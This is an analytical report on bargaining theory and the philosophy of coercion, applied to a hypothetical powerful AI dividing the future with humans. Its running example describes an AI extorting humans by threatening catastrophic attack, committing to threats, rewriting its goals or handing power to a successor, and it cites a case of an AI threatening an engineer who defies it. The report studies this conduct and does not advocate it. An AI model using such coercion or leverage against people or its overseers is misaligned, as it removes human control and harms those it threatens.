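# Threat points, extortion and the fairness of dividing the future under coercion

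## What is a threat point, and how does the power to destroy move it?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties settle on one agreement when several would leave them all better off. Wage talks are the usual example. Many different wages would suit both a firm and a union better than a strike, and theorists try to work out which of those wages rational negotiators would choose. Nearly every answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. A worker with another job lined up can hold out for a better deal, and so can a firm with a full warehouse.

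A party can improve its position by making its own fallback better or the other party's fallback worse. Economists call the disagreement point a threat point when one side deliberately chooses it to press the other. A party's threat advantage is the extra share it gains because it can hurt the other more than the other can hurt it. Extortion here means using a threat to obtain more than one would have received without it.

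Suppose humans and a powerful AI with its own aims must divide the resources of the long-term future. Each could do something worthwhile with part of those resources alone, but both would do better under a joint plan. If the AI can also destroy whatever the humans would have had without a deal, the standard theory implies that rational humans would concede it a larger share of the joint plan, possibly without any attack ever taking place. The mathematics shows how much larger that share would be and on what assumptions, but it is easy to misread as answering the separate question of whether the humans would have any reason, of justice or of prudence, to hand the share over.

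### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the field its standard answer. Nash measures each side's payoff by its utility, a number that reflects how the side would choose between gambles. If a side is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a coin toss between a better one and a worse one, the guaranteed outcome's utility is halfway between the other two. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

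The feasible outcomes are all the pairs of payoffs (x1, x2) that some agreement could bring about, including agreements to toss a coin between two plans. The disagreement point is the pair (d1, d2). The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible pair that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

maximise (x1 − d1)(x2 − d2), with neither side below its own fallback.

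Nash derived the rule of maximising this product from four axioms about what a reasonable solution must look like, without assuming that the parties care about the product itself. Efficiency means that the parties do not settle on an outcome if another would be better for both. Symmetry means that both get the same if the feasible outcomes and the disagreement point look exactly the same from both sides. Scale invariance means that changing the zero or the unit of one side's utility scale does not change the actual deal. Nash builds this condition into his account of utility, while *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) lists it as a separate axiom. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set of possibilities, they still choose it when some of the other possibilities disappear.

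The proof starts by setting the disagreement point at (0, 0) and choosing units so that the product of the payoffs is largest at (1, 1). Every feasible outcome then lies on or below the line x1 + x2 = 2. If one lay above it, a lottery giving that outcome a small chance, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product greater than 1, which contradicts (1, 1) being the maximum. We can therefore enclose the feasible outcomes in a large square that has one side on that line and is symmetric between the two parties. If everything in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would together select (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) remains the solution when we remove the outcomes that are not feasible, and by scale invariance it is also the solution in the original units.

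Nash's example is a barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects between them and have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. On the utilities that Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but these gains can't be compared because the two scales have no common unit. Nash shows that if both could also pay each other in a medium they value at a constant rate, such as money, they would make equal profits in that medium.

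Economists call this the case of transferable value, and the whole of the running example below belongs to it. Let S be the largest total that the two sides can produce together, so that x2 = S − x1. The product becomes (x1 − d1)(S − x1 − d2). Setting its derivative with respect to x1 equal to zero gives

x1 = (S + d1 − d2)/2 and x2 = (S + d2 − d1)/2.

Each side receives its fallback plus half of the amount by which the agreement's total value exceeds the sum of the two fallbacks. Only the difference between the fallbacks, d1 − d2, affects how that total is split, so if both fall by the same amount, neither side's share changes.

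Bargaining rules that drop one of Nash's axioms still depend on the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which drops independence of irrelevant alternatives, gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could have gained, with both measured from the disagreement point. The egalitarian solution gives both sides equal gains over that point. With transferable value, the most that either side could gain is the same sum, S − d1 − d2, so both rules give the same split as Nash's. Kalai and Kalai (2011) show in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that, for two parties with full information and transferable value, all the major solutions of this kind still coincide when the parties choose their threats.

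### The running example

Payoffs are in units of value, listed as (humans, AI). Zero stands for an empty future, and a negative number for a future worse than an empty one. The joint plan produces 100 units, divided (50, 50) if neither side transfers anything to the other. If the two sides live apart, each on its own part of the resources, the result is (40, 40). In the costly-attack case, the result of an attack by the AI is (−40, 30), which is a catastrophe for the humans and leaves the AI 10 units worse off than if it had left them alone.

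If the disagreement point is living apart, cooperation adds 20 to what the two sides would have anyway. Each side takes half of that, and the split is 50/50. If the threat point is the attack instead, the humans' share becomes (100 − 40 − 30)/2 = 15, and the AI's becomes (100 + 30 + 40)/2 = 85. Each side still gains 55 over its fallback, but the humans end with 15, far below the 40 they would have had if the AI had lived elsewhere.

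Finally, suppose the humans also have a weapon, so that a breakdown would reduce both sides to −40. The fallbacks are then equal, so the split returns to 50/50.

| What happens if talks fail | Fallback payoffs (humans, AI) | Split of the 100 units | Total lost if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sides live apart | (40, 40) | 50/50 | 20 |
| The AI attacks | (−40, 30) | 15/85 | 110 |
| Each side devastates the other | (−40, −40) | 50/50 | 180 |

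The last column matters as much as the shares. If the humans match the AI's weapon, the formula gives them 50 units again, but a failed negotiation would now destroy nine times as much as one between two unarmed neighbours. The formula doesn't account for this danger, because in Nash's model the bargainers always agree.

### Choosing a threat

Nash's 1950 model excludes attacks because it covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The situation therefore fixes the disagreement point, and neither party chooses it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases involving threats. "Threat" has a wider meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. In a survey of strategic bargaining, Houba and Bolt count as threats all the actions that negotiators can take outside the negotiating room, such as calling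 a strike or starting a trade war. By that definition, even saying "we'll go our separate ways" is a threat. Elsewhere in this report, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline unless they comply.

The extended model is a game in two stages. In the first, each side independently declares what it will do if the talks fail, and the two declarations together fix the disagreement point. In the second, the sides divide the gains according to the Nash bargaining solution, measured from that point. Both sides foresee this division, so each picks the threat that will bring it the largest final share, given the other's threat. Because the final deal is always efficient, a threat that gives one side more leaves the other with less, so their interests in the first stage are directly opposed. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the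 two sides the same final payoffs.

With transferable value, the AI's final share is (S + d2 − d1)/2, so its best threat is the one that makes d2 − d1 as large as possible. Each unit of harm the threatened action would do to the humans raises the AI's share by half a unit, and each unit it would do to the AI lowers that share by half a unit. A threat is therefore worth making whenever it would hurt the target more than the threatener. In the costly-attack case, the attack would harm the humans by 80 units and the AI by 10, so threatening it raises the AI's share by half the difference, 35 units, from 50 to 85. An attack that did the same harm to the humans but left the AI at −39, a loss of 79 units, would still be worth threatening, though it would raise the AI's share by only half a unit.

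The one-for-one rate holds only because the AI receives every unit that the humans give up. If value transfers at a different rate around the agreed split, that rate determines which threats benefit the AI. This follows from the geometry in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007). Suppose each unit that the humans gave up were worth only half a unit to the AI. The AI would then gain from a slightly harsher threat only if the added harshness took less than half a unit from the AI for every unit it took from the humans. An AI with little use for what the humans can give it therefore has little reason to sacrifice much for the ability to threaten them.

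The humans have the same reason to arm. Suppose that their weapon would do to the AI what the AI's would do to them, so that an unanswered human strike would produce (30, −40). If the AI declares that it will live apart, threatening to strike raises the humans' share from 50 to 85. If the AI declares an attack, threatening to strike raises their share from 15 to 50. The AI has the same incentives, so each side threatens to strike, whatever it expects the other to do. The threat point becomes (−40, −40), and they split the total 50/50, as they would have with no weapons.

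The payoff each side can guarantee itself is a poor guide to its threat advantage. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give an example in which each of two players can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 and no more. The first player chooses either the pair of outcomes (2, 1) and (−1, −2) or the pair (−2, −1) and (1, 2), and the second player decides which outcome in the pair occurs. By choosing the first pair, the first player can guarantee finishing one unit ahead. The largest total payoff is 3, and the solution divides it 2 to 1. The general method is to replace each outcome with the difference between the two payoffs, work out who would win the resulting zero-sum game and by how much, and split the largest total so that the final payoffs differ by that amount. Kalai and Kalai use this method to define a value for games, which they call the coco value.

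The formula also covers threats that create only a risk of disaster, which strategists have studied since the Cold War. If the AI arranges for a breakdown to lead to an attack with probability q and to living apart otherwise, the fallbacks become 40 − 80q for the humans and 40 − 10q for the AI, and the humans' share becomes 50 − 35q. A ten per cent risk moves the split to 46.5/53.5, which leaves the humans with less than the 50 units they would get without the threat but more than the 40 they would get by living apart from a peaceful AI. Their share falls below 40 only when q exceeds two sevenths, about 29 per cent.

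The analysis also extends to larger groups, where the value of a threat depends on who else holds the same power. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a regulator who can block the output of a large number of people, and calculate that this power is worth about 25 per cent of the total output to its holder. If two regulators must both approve the output, their positions are together worth 42 per cent. If either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5 per cent, because neither regulator can do much damage alone. A penalty for obstruction lowers these values quickly. When the expected punishment equals a fraction c of the output that the regulator destroys, the value of a single regulator's position is multiplied by (1 − c)². A punishment equal to half of the damage therefore removes three quarters of the position's value, so rule-makers can reduce threat advantage without taking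 away anyone's power to block.

### Commitment and credibility

The story so far assumes that the AI would carry out its threat. If the humans refuse its demand, the AI must choose between attacking, which gives it 30, and living apart, which gives it 40. Attacking would lose it 10 units and gain it nothing, so a rational AI that was free to choose would not attack. Humans who understood this would ignore the threat, so the real disagreement point would be (40, 40) and the split would be 50/50.

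A threat is credible if its target has good reason to expect that the threatener would carry it out. In the costly-attack case the threat is credible only if the AI has taken some step in advance that takes away its freedom to relent, or makes relenting more expensive than attacking. Such a step is a commitment. Familiar examples are burning the bridges behind one's own army, handing the decision to an agent with orders not to listen, and staking a reputation that is worth more than the present quarrel. An AI might perhaps do it by setting up an automatic mechanism that the humans could inspect. (In the profitable-attack case, where the AI would do better by attacking than by living apart, it would need no commitment at all.)

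Nash's game assumes that players can commit to their threats. Kalai and Kalai quote a definition by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, under which a bargaining situation has variable threats only if each player can choose among several ways of retaliating and commit to the one he has chosen. If the players cannot do this, the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement, and Nash's 1950 theory applies.

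Some economists doubt that a fallback should always count as a disagreement point, even if a party would willingly take it. Ray and Vohra recount the argument of Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, who separated the payoffs during a deadlock from the outside option, the best a party can get by leaving the talks. A threat to leave is credible only if leaving would give the party more than the deal on the table. The outside option therefore sets a minimum for a party's share, and affects the split only when that share would otherwise fall below it. Binmore and his colleagues supported this view with a model of alternating offers and with experiments. On their reasoning, an AI that expects 50 from an agreement gains nothing by pointing out that it could have 40 alone, or 30 after an attack.

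The humans' outside option, which is to live apart and get 40, does not protect them in the same way. An outside option protects a party only if that party can take it without the other's cooperation, and living apart in peace depends on the AI. The humans can still refuse the deal, but the AI's commitment means that refusing would no longer get them 40, so they accept 15.

The humans have no reason to pay unless payment prevents the attack, so the AI must also be able to commit to not attacking once it is paid. An AI that can bind itself to attack after a refusal may be unable to make this second commitment. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, study an aggressor who demands concessions under threat of war when neither side can make binding promises. They find that a continuous stream of payments appeases the aggressor better than a lump sum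 does. An aggressor who has already been paid in full has no future payments to lose by renewing the threat.

In Nash's game, players can commit to carrying out threats but not to ignoring them. Once both sides have declared their threats, the division follows. If humans could visibly commit beforehand to rejecting every offer below 50, they would be playing a different game, and the 15/85 split would not follow from Nash's analysis.

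### A firmer footing

Even if one grants commitment, it is not obvious why bargainers at the second stage should reach Nash's solution, because the demand game he used to model this stage has many equilibria. Each side names the payoff it wants. If the two demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get their threat-point payoffs. With the attack as the threat point, demands of 15 and 85 are in equilibrium, since neither side can ask for more without losing the deal. Demands of 60 and 40, or of 0 and 100, are also in equilibrium.

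Nash proposed making the parties slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so that demands adding up to slightly more than 100 still have some chance of success. Each side must then weigh a larger demand against a larger risk of failure, and the side that would lose more by failure has a stronger reason to hold back. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, Nash argued, the only pair of demands sure to survive is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. He only sketched this argument. Abreu and Pearce (2015) formalised it in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* and showed that it holds for a wide range of ways to introduce the uncertainty. They then applied the same reasoning to bargaining without a final date, in which the parties interact period after period until they sign a contract. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem there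 than in Nash's single encounter.

The earlier paper by the same two economists, from 2007, also reaches Nash's answer, but through reputation. It shows in more detail how a threat affects bargaining over time. Two parties negotiate while taking actions that affect each other, as two countries do when they impose tariffs during trade talks. Each is almost certainly rational, but there is a tiny chance that it is a stubborn type that will never lower its demand or change its conduct. Rational parties imitate stubborn ones, and the negotiation turns into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

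The running example shows who gives in if its numbers are read as value per year. The AI demands 85 and keeps attacking during the talks, while the humans hold out for 50. While they wait, the humans get −40 a year instead of the 15 they could have by conceding, a loss of 55. The AI gets 30 instead of 50, a loss of 20. Because delay hurts the humans so much, they will keep waiting only if they think the AI is quite likely to yield soon. In equilibrium, a rational AI must therefore yield at a high rate, so each day it does not yield makes it look more like the stubborn type. By Abreu and Pearce's formula, the AI's reputation for stubbornness grows nearly three times as fast as the humans' (55 against 20). Each side must become certain that the other is stubborn at the same moment, which is possible only if the humans concede at the very start with some probability. That probability is close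 to one when the initial chance of stubbornness is tiny on both sides. If the two sides had lived apart during the talks, the humans would have been receiving 40 a year while they considered an offer of 15, and they could have waited forever.

From this Abreu and Pearce conclude that a party can secure almost exactly its payoff in Nash's threat game by demanding that payoff, accepting nothing less, and carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other side agrees. The result relies on a small doubt about whether the other side is bluffing, which is more believable than simply assuming commitment. But it also requires that the stubborn types include one that behaves just as Nash recommends, and that the parties can sign contracts enforced by a third party or some other device. Without such contracts, Abreu and Pearce note, reputation is not enough to single out one division, and a great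 many outcomes are again possible. It is far from clear who would enforce a contract between humanity and an AI that could devastate it.

The fit with the running example is also imperfect because the AI's attack is unlike a tariff or a blockade, which can begin mildly, continue during the talks and stop on the day of the agreement. An attack that destroys most of what the humans value cannot be undone, so the AI could not use it to apply pressure while it waits. If the threat is a single irreversible attack, the original commitment problem returns in full. The reputational argument therefore supports the 15/85 split best where the AI can inflict harm gradually.

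### A prediction about rational bargainers

Nash describes his solution as the amount of satisfaction that each individual "should expect to get from the situation". This wording is predictive, and the prediction assumes that both parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully, and are equal in bargaining skill. The symmetry axiom expresses the assumption of equal skill, not a claim that the parties are morally entitled to equal treatment. But Nash also writes of "fair bargains" in the same paper, and later authors have continued to use the language of both prediction and fairness. Kalai and Kalai address much of their analysis to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome, and they decline to offer it as a description of what people do.

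Kohlberg and Neyman use essentially the same mathematics to estimate what an official's power of obstruction is worth in bribes. Their figure of 25 per cent does not imply that a corrupt regulator deserves a quarter of the economy, and the 15/85 split likewise does not imply that the AI deserves its 85. If the AI can commit itself to the attack, the humans cannot commit themselves to refuse, and both can rely on the contract, then rational humans should expect to end up with 15. One can accept every step of that derivation and still agree with John Rawls that threat advantage is no basis for a conception of justice.

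## What separates a threat from an offer?

Nash's solution depends only on what the parties get if they agree and what they get if they don't, so it gives the same result for a robbery and a sale whenever those payoffs match. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats of large-scale harm, gives an example of extortion. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Both are better off if he pays than if she presses the button, just as both parties to a trade are better off than they would be without it.

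An innocent story can have the same payoffs. Bob's $10,000 is now a crop that will rot unless somebody drives it to market, and Alice has a lorry that will cost her $500 if it stands idle. She offers to carry the crop for $1,000. They end up with the same sums as before, whether or not they agree, and Nash's solution would have Bob pay $4,750 in both stories. But if Bob had never met Alice, he would have lost the whole crop, whereas in the story about the button he would have kept his $10,000.

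Telling the cases apart requires a third number, *n*, which is what the recipient has at the baseline. Let *a* be what he gets by complying and *b* what he gets by refusing. A simple offer has a > n = b, since refusing it leaves him where he was. A simple threat has n > a > b, since he loses by complying and loses more by refusing. For Bob, *a* is 9,000 and *b* is 0 in both stories, but *n* is 0 with the crop and 10,000 with the button.

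Philosophers disagree about how to find *n*, and the wording of a proposal helps little. Scott Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, imagines selling his first edition of *On Liberty* to someone who badly wants it. He is only driving a hard bargain, even though one could describe him as demanding an exorbitant sum and threatening to keep the book.

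### Nozick's two baselines

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, according to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*. Nozick usually compares a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than that, and an offer if it would leave him better off.

According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick, a threat coerces its target only if he knows about it and gives way at least partly to avoid the harm. He must also expect to be worse off if he defies the threat and suffers the consequence than if he complies. Someone who says "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" doesn't coerce the other person, who loses nothing by talking to someone who can't hear.

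The same proposal can be a threat from one person and an offer from another, depending on the expected course of events. Suppose a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict says he will stop unless the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat because the addict expected the sales to continue. If a stranger proposed to supply drugs on the same condition, it would be an offer, because the addict expected nothing from him.

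Nozick's best-known example shows that expectation alone can't separate threats from offers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

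David Lyons, among others, objected that Nozick's rule gives too much weight to the recipient's preferences. A slave who had come to believe that he deserved his beatings might not prefer the moral baseline, and the rule would then count the owner's words as an offer. Changing the rule to consider the slave's interests instead of his opinions would give up preference as the way to choose between the baselines. It would also leave unexplained why morality should override expectation for the slave but not for, say, a shopper who thinks bread ought to be cheaper.

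### Subtracting the proposer

Harry Frankfurt had a different objection. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Frankfurt from the same course, illustrates it with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected to be, but he has only made them a worse offer. Frankfurt proposed comparing the recipient's position with what it would have been if the proposer had never intervened. Without the merchant, the customers could not buy his goods at any price, so selling at the higher price is still an offer.

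In the costly-attack case, the subtraction baseline is the 40 the humans would have if the AI left them alone. The attack would reduce them to −40, so the AI's demand is a threat. The baseline also has the advantage that an aggressor can't lower it by habitual abuse. The slave would not be beaten if his owner were absent, no matter how many mornings the owner has beaten him.

The subtraction test, which compares a proposal with what would happen without the AI, gives a less comfortable result when the AI can help. Suppose an asteroid would reduce the humans to −40 units, and the AI could deflect it by giving up one unit of its own. The AI says it will do so only if the humans join the plan and accept 15 of the 100 units. Without the AI, the asteroid would strike, so by this test alone the proposal is an offer, as it would be on any terms that left the humans above −40.

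Frankfurt accepts that refusing a benefit can amount to a threat when the proposer has the recipient "in his power". The recipient must be unable to get the benefit readily from anyone else, need it to avoid a serious decline in welfare, and face an unfair or improper price. A man with magic boots that could carry him instantly out of a robber's reach would not be in the robber's power, however alarming the demand. The humans under the asteroid have no comparable escape, so the AI's proposal is a threat if 85 units is an unfair price for one unit of effort.

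The most serious objection is that this condition brings morality back into a test that seemed to do without it, because applying the condition requires a view about fair prices. Frankfurt's defenders can answer that the problem arises only for withheld benefits. If the AI threatens to attack, removing the AI from the situation also removes the attack, and we can see this without a theory of fair prices.

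Frankfurt distinguishes facing a threat from being coerced by it. A person who hands over his wallet because he judges it sensible has still made a choice. In Frankfurt's strict sense, a threat coerces only when the victim can't resist the desire to avoid the harm and would prefer not to act on that desire. By that standard, humans who calmly calculated that 15 was better than −40 would have given in to a threat without being coerced.

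### What people have a right to expect

In a 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer gave morality the central role in defining coercion. He argued that a threat has the usual moral and legal effects of coercion only if carrying it out would leave the recipient worse off than he has a right to be, and only if he is entitled to give in. Whether he is entitled to give in depends on what the threatener demands. In Kiener's example, a person may damage a car to save his own arm but may not kill somebody to save his flowers.

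*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, lists three tests he considers for setting the baseline. The statistical test is based on what would normally follow from the recipient's present position, the moral test on what he has a right to, and the phenomenological test on how the proposal seems to him. The tests can give different results, as when a passer-by will save a drowning man only if he promises to pay $10,000. The proposal is an offer by the statistical test, because the man would otherwise drown. If the passer-by has a duty to rescue him, it is a threat by the moral test, because the man has a right to be saved for free.

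Wertheimer doesn't think one baseline is correct for every purpose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that, on his own analysis, deciding when coercion is wrong or reduces the victim's responsibility requires a moral baseline. The notes add that throwing a person overboard violates her rights, but it is less clear that refusing to pull her out does. If it doesn't, a stranger could charge her any price for rescue without threatening her.

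Supporters of moral baselines argue that only a moral baseline can distinguish "Sleep with me or I will fire you" from "Do your job or I will fire you", since the employee loses the same job either way. Their opponents reply that a police officer who says "Drop the gun or I will shoot" also coerces, though legitimately. They add that a moral definition of coercion is circular, because if we need to know that an act was wrong before we can call it coercive, we can't then explain why it was wrong by saying it was coercive.

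Suppose the humans complain that the AI coerced them into accepting 15. The complaint is circular if it assumes that they had a right to 50, because that assumes an answer to the question of how to divide the future fairly. But they can instead assume only a right not to be attacked, which puts the moral baseline at 40, the value of living apart. One can accept that right without any view about how to divide the 20 units that cooperation adds. David Gauthier uses a baseline of roughly this kind in his theory of justice.

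### Proposals that are both

Some proposals promise a benefit for complying and harm for refusing, so that a > n > b. Hillel Steiner called them throffers. Frankfurt's example is a judge who tells a convicted thief that he will go to prison for ten years unless he pays a fine of fifty dollars. The judge threatens the thief with prison but also offers him freedom for a much smaller fine than the judge could fairly have set.

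The running example becomes a throffer when the AI threatens only a small risk of attack. At a risk of 10 per cent, the humans get 46.5 units by agreeing and 32 on average by refusing. They would get 40 by living apart, so agreeing leaves them better off and refusing leaves them worse off. The AI can truthfully say that they gain from the deal as a whole, but it is still extortion, because the AI gets more than it would have without the threat. If the risk is large enough to push the humans' share below 40, the proposal becomes a simple threat.

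Critics of this idea can point out that whether a proposal is a throffer depends on the baseline. If the humans are entitled to an equal split of the joint plan, *n* is 50 and even the mildest of these proposals is a simple threat. The best reply is to separate the threat from the offer. The AI could have offered to cooperate without arranging any risk of attack, and compared with that offer, the threat leaves the humans 3.5 units worse off, whatever the whole proposal is called.

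David Zimmerman describes a related way to exploit people without openly threatening them. An employer offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing him from looking for work elsewhere. The job is better than unemployment, so the proposal is an offer by the statistical test, which Zimmerman accepts for threats. He argues that the offer is still coercive because the employer has kept the worker out of a better situation. An AI could do the same by first making the humans unable to live on their own and then offering them terms.

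### The power to enforce

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that coercion is the use of greater power to constrain what another person can do, whether by locking him up or by threatening to. He thinks the search for the right baseline starts in the wrong place, because Nozick and his successors examine the pressure on the victim and say little about what enables the coercer to apply it. A child with a water pistol can make the same demand as a man with a gun, but lacks the power to enforce it. Anderson revives an older view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces from Thomas Aquinas to the 1960s, that coercion is mainly the use or threat of force by those strong enough to impose their will.

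Anderson tests Nozick's account with the example of Smith, who tells Jones that he will smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones pays him $50. Under most theories based on pressure, this counts as coercion as soon as Jones believes Smith and pays. Anderson asks why Jones can't lock the car in a garage, retaliate or rely on the police, and what Smith would gain by smashing the car after Jones had refused. Unless these questions have answers that favour Smith, he has no real power over Jones, and Jones has little reason to pay.

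The mutual-devastation version of the running example fits this account well. If the humans and the AI can do equal damage to each other, neither can dictate terms by threatening destruction, and Anderson says that an attempt at coercion can fail in this way. The asteroid is a harder case for him. He would not ordinarily count an AI as coercive if it demanded something in return for rescuing the humans from a danger it did not create. He would take a different view if it had first disabled the humans' own defences, or if it had gained control of something essential and used that control to exclude them from it.

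The main difficulty is that many threats seem coercive even though the threatener has no such power over the target. A kidnapper controls the child but makes his demand of the parents. Anderson replies that the parents have a duty to protect the child, so power over the child gives the kidnapper power over them. He accepts that this doesn't cover people who pay only from affection. He also accepts that armed self-defence can be coercive, and calls it justified coercion. His approach therefore can't establish that an aggressor has done wrong, but unlike a baseline alone, it explains why anyone would take the aggressor seriously.

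### The strategic test

Writers on decision theory who advise agents to refuse threats usually define a threat more narrowly than the rest of this report does. They count a proposal as a threat only if carrying it out would involve a loss that the threatener would accept only to influence the target. This strategic test compares the threatened action with the threatener's outside option. In the costly-attack case, the AI would get 30 by attacking and 40 by living apart. Its only reason to give up those 10 units would be to influence the humans, so the proposal is a threat.

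Drawing the line there is useful in practice because an AI that would attack only in the hope of being paid has no motive to attack if it is sure the humans will refuse. If the attack is worthwhile in itself, the AI still has a motive even when they refuse.

A bank that will repossess a house unless its owner pays the mortgage does not make a threat by this test. Repossession recovers some of the money that the bank lent, so the bank would prefer it to an unpaid loan even if nobody could be influenced by it. A borrower who ignored the bank's letters on the principle of never giving in to threats would lose the house. (A bank that repossessed at a loss, purely to frighten its other borrowers, would be harder to classify, since it would be paying to influence someone, though not the family it evicted.)

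Nozick drew a similar line between threats and warnings. An employer who would rather stay in business, but resolves to close the factory if the workers vote for a union, is threatening them. An employer who would close anyway, and tells the workers only to inform them, is warning them. The handout on Nozick includes a case it marks as disputed, in which an employer would truly prefer to close but announces it in the hope of changing the vote. By the strategic test this is not a threat, because he loses nothing he wants to keep by closing the factory.

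The test gives odd results in the other direction too. A state that imprisons thieves spends money on prisons largely to discourage theft, so by this standard the criminal law is full of threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* deals with this by separating retaliation, meaning harm in response to another's harmful act, from extortion, but says the lines remain blurred. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency would technically extort a selfish person who would otherwise walk past, yet most people have reason to want such a law.

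### The profitable-attack case

In the profitable-attack case, an attack yields (−40, 60) instead of the running example's (−40, 30), perhaps because the AI can make better use of the humans' resources once they are gone. Living apart still yields (40, 40), so the AI gains 20 units by attacking. The attack no longer counts as a threat under the strategic test, but it still does under the rights-based baseline, because it would do the same thing to the humans, and their right not to suffer it doesn't depend on whether the attacker profits.

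On Nozick's expected baseline, the AI's demand becomes an offer, because the humans should expect an attack, just as the slave should expect his beating, and the AI proposes to spare them. Frankfurt's baseline gives a clear answer only once we decide what to remove. If we remove only the proposal, the attack still happens, so the proposal is an offer. If we remove everything the AI does to the humans, they have 40, so it is a threat. The second reading is closer to Frankfurt's comparison with a world in which the proposer never intervened.

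A lot of value depends on how the humans respond to this case. If the attack is the disagreement point, Nash's formula gives the humans (100 − 40 − 60)/2 = 0 and the AI all 100 units. Binmore and his colleagues treat a party's outside option only as a minimum for its share. Their reasoning gives the humans 40 units and the AI 60, because the AI won't accept less than the 60 it could seize. The humans would then get the same amount as they would have had by living apart in peace.

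The strategic test can also give different results for nearly identical cases. If an attack is worth 39 to the AI, the humans face a threat and Nash's formula gives them 10.5. If it is worth 41, they face no threat and get 9.5. Nothing in the humans' position justifies treating these cases so differently, and a small error in estimating the AI's payoffs would lead to the wrong classification.

The same difficulty appears in a common example in discussions of the strategic test, in which bandits tell a village of farmers "give me half your wheat or die". Suppose the harvest is 100 sacks, and the bandits would lose the equivalent of 60 sacks in wounds and dead men if they killed the farmers. The bandits get 50 sacks if the farmers comply, a net 40 if they kill the farmers and take everything, and nothing if they go away. Since 40 is better than nothing, they would attack even if they had no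 hope of frightening anyone into complying, so by that test the demand is not a threat. If the farmers had a wall that raised the bandits' losses to 110 sacks, attacking would leave the bandits 10 sacks worse off, and the same demand would be a threat.

Most people would call both cases robbery. Anderson observes that robbers are often believable because they could get what they want by force, even though they would do better if the victim cooperated. The strategic test therefore excludes some of the most credible threats. Its defenders can fairly reply that they want to know when refusing would help, and that the farmers may have good reason to pay people they rightly condemn.

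The farmers' main problem is that they can't see how much a fight would hurt the bandits. Bandits who would be worse off fighting have an incentive to look eager to fight. This makes the rule "refuse every threat" hard to follow, because the farmers must first estimate how much a fight would hurt the bandits, using evidence that the bandits control.

### Manufactured preferences

The AI in the costly-attack case could go beyond pretending and rewrite its goals so that it values the attack at 60. It would then not be bluffing, and judged only by its present preferences, its demand would no longer be a threat. It could get the same result by giving its weapons to a delegate that likes destruction. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an AI that can't be sure it will survive to punish an engineer who defies it, and therefore tells him that a later version of itself will do so.

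If humans refused threats but gave in to anyone who truly wanted to hurt them, they would reward the AI for creating a successor with that desire. Supporters of the strategic test therefore also apply it to the agent's history. If an earlier agent would not have wanted the attack, and created the later preference to influence the humans, the demand still counts as a threat. The original AI valued the attack at 30 and living apart at 40, so it would not have wanted the attack, even if its successor does.

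The same reasoning applies to investments that change the payoffs without changing anyone's goals. Suppose the AI can build factories that would raise the value of an attack from 30 to 60. If building them takes 15 units, building and then attacking leaves the AI with 45, more than the 40 from living apart, so it might build them even if it didn't want to pressure the humans. If building them takes 25, it would be left with only 35, and its only reason to build them would be to pressure the humans. Once the factories exist, an attack is worth 60 in both cases, so the humans can't tell whether they face a threat unless they know how many units the AI used and why it built the factories.

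Looking at history becomes harder when no earlier agent planned anything. Training that rewards an AI whenever its aggression wins concessions might produce an AI that likes aggression for its own sake, though neither the AI nor its developers chose this as a way to extort. The preference would exist because threats had worked, which is the pattern the strategic test was meant to discourage, but it couldn't be traced back to a threatener. Strategic self-alteration also gives each side a reason to bind itself before the other does, which leads to commitment races.

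### When would an AI prefer to destroy?

The profitable-attack case assumes that the AI does better without the humans. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, questions how often that would be true. In his model, an AI is far more capable than people, doesn't care about their welfare, and wants something they produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. If the humans can punish theft, and they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI trades with them. Thompson also considers an AI that humans can't punish.

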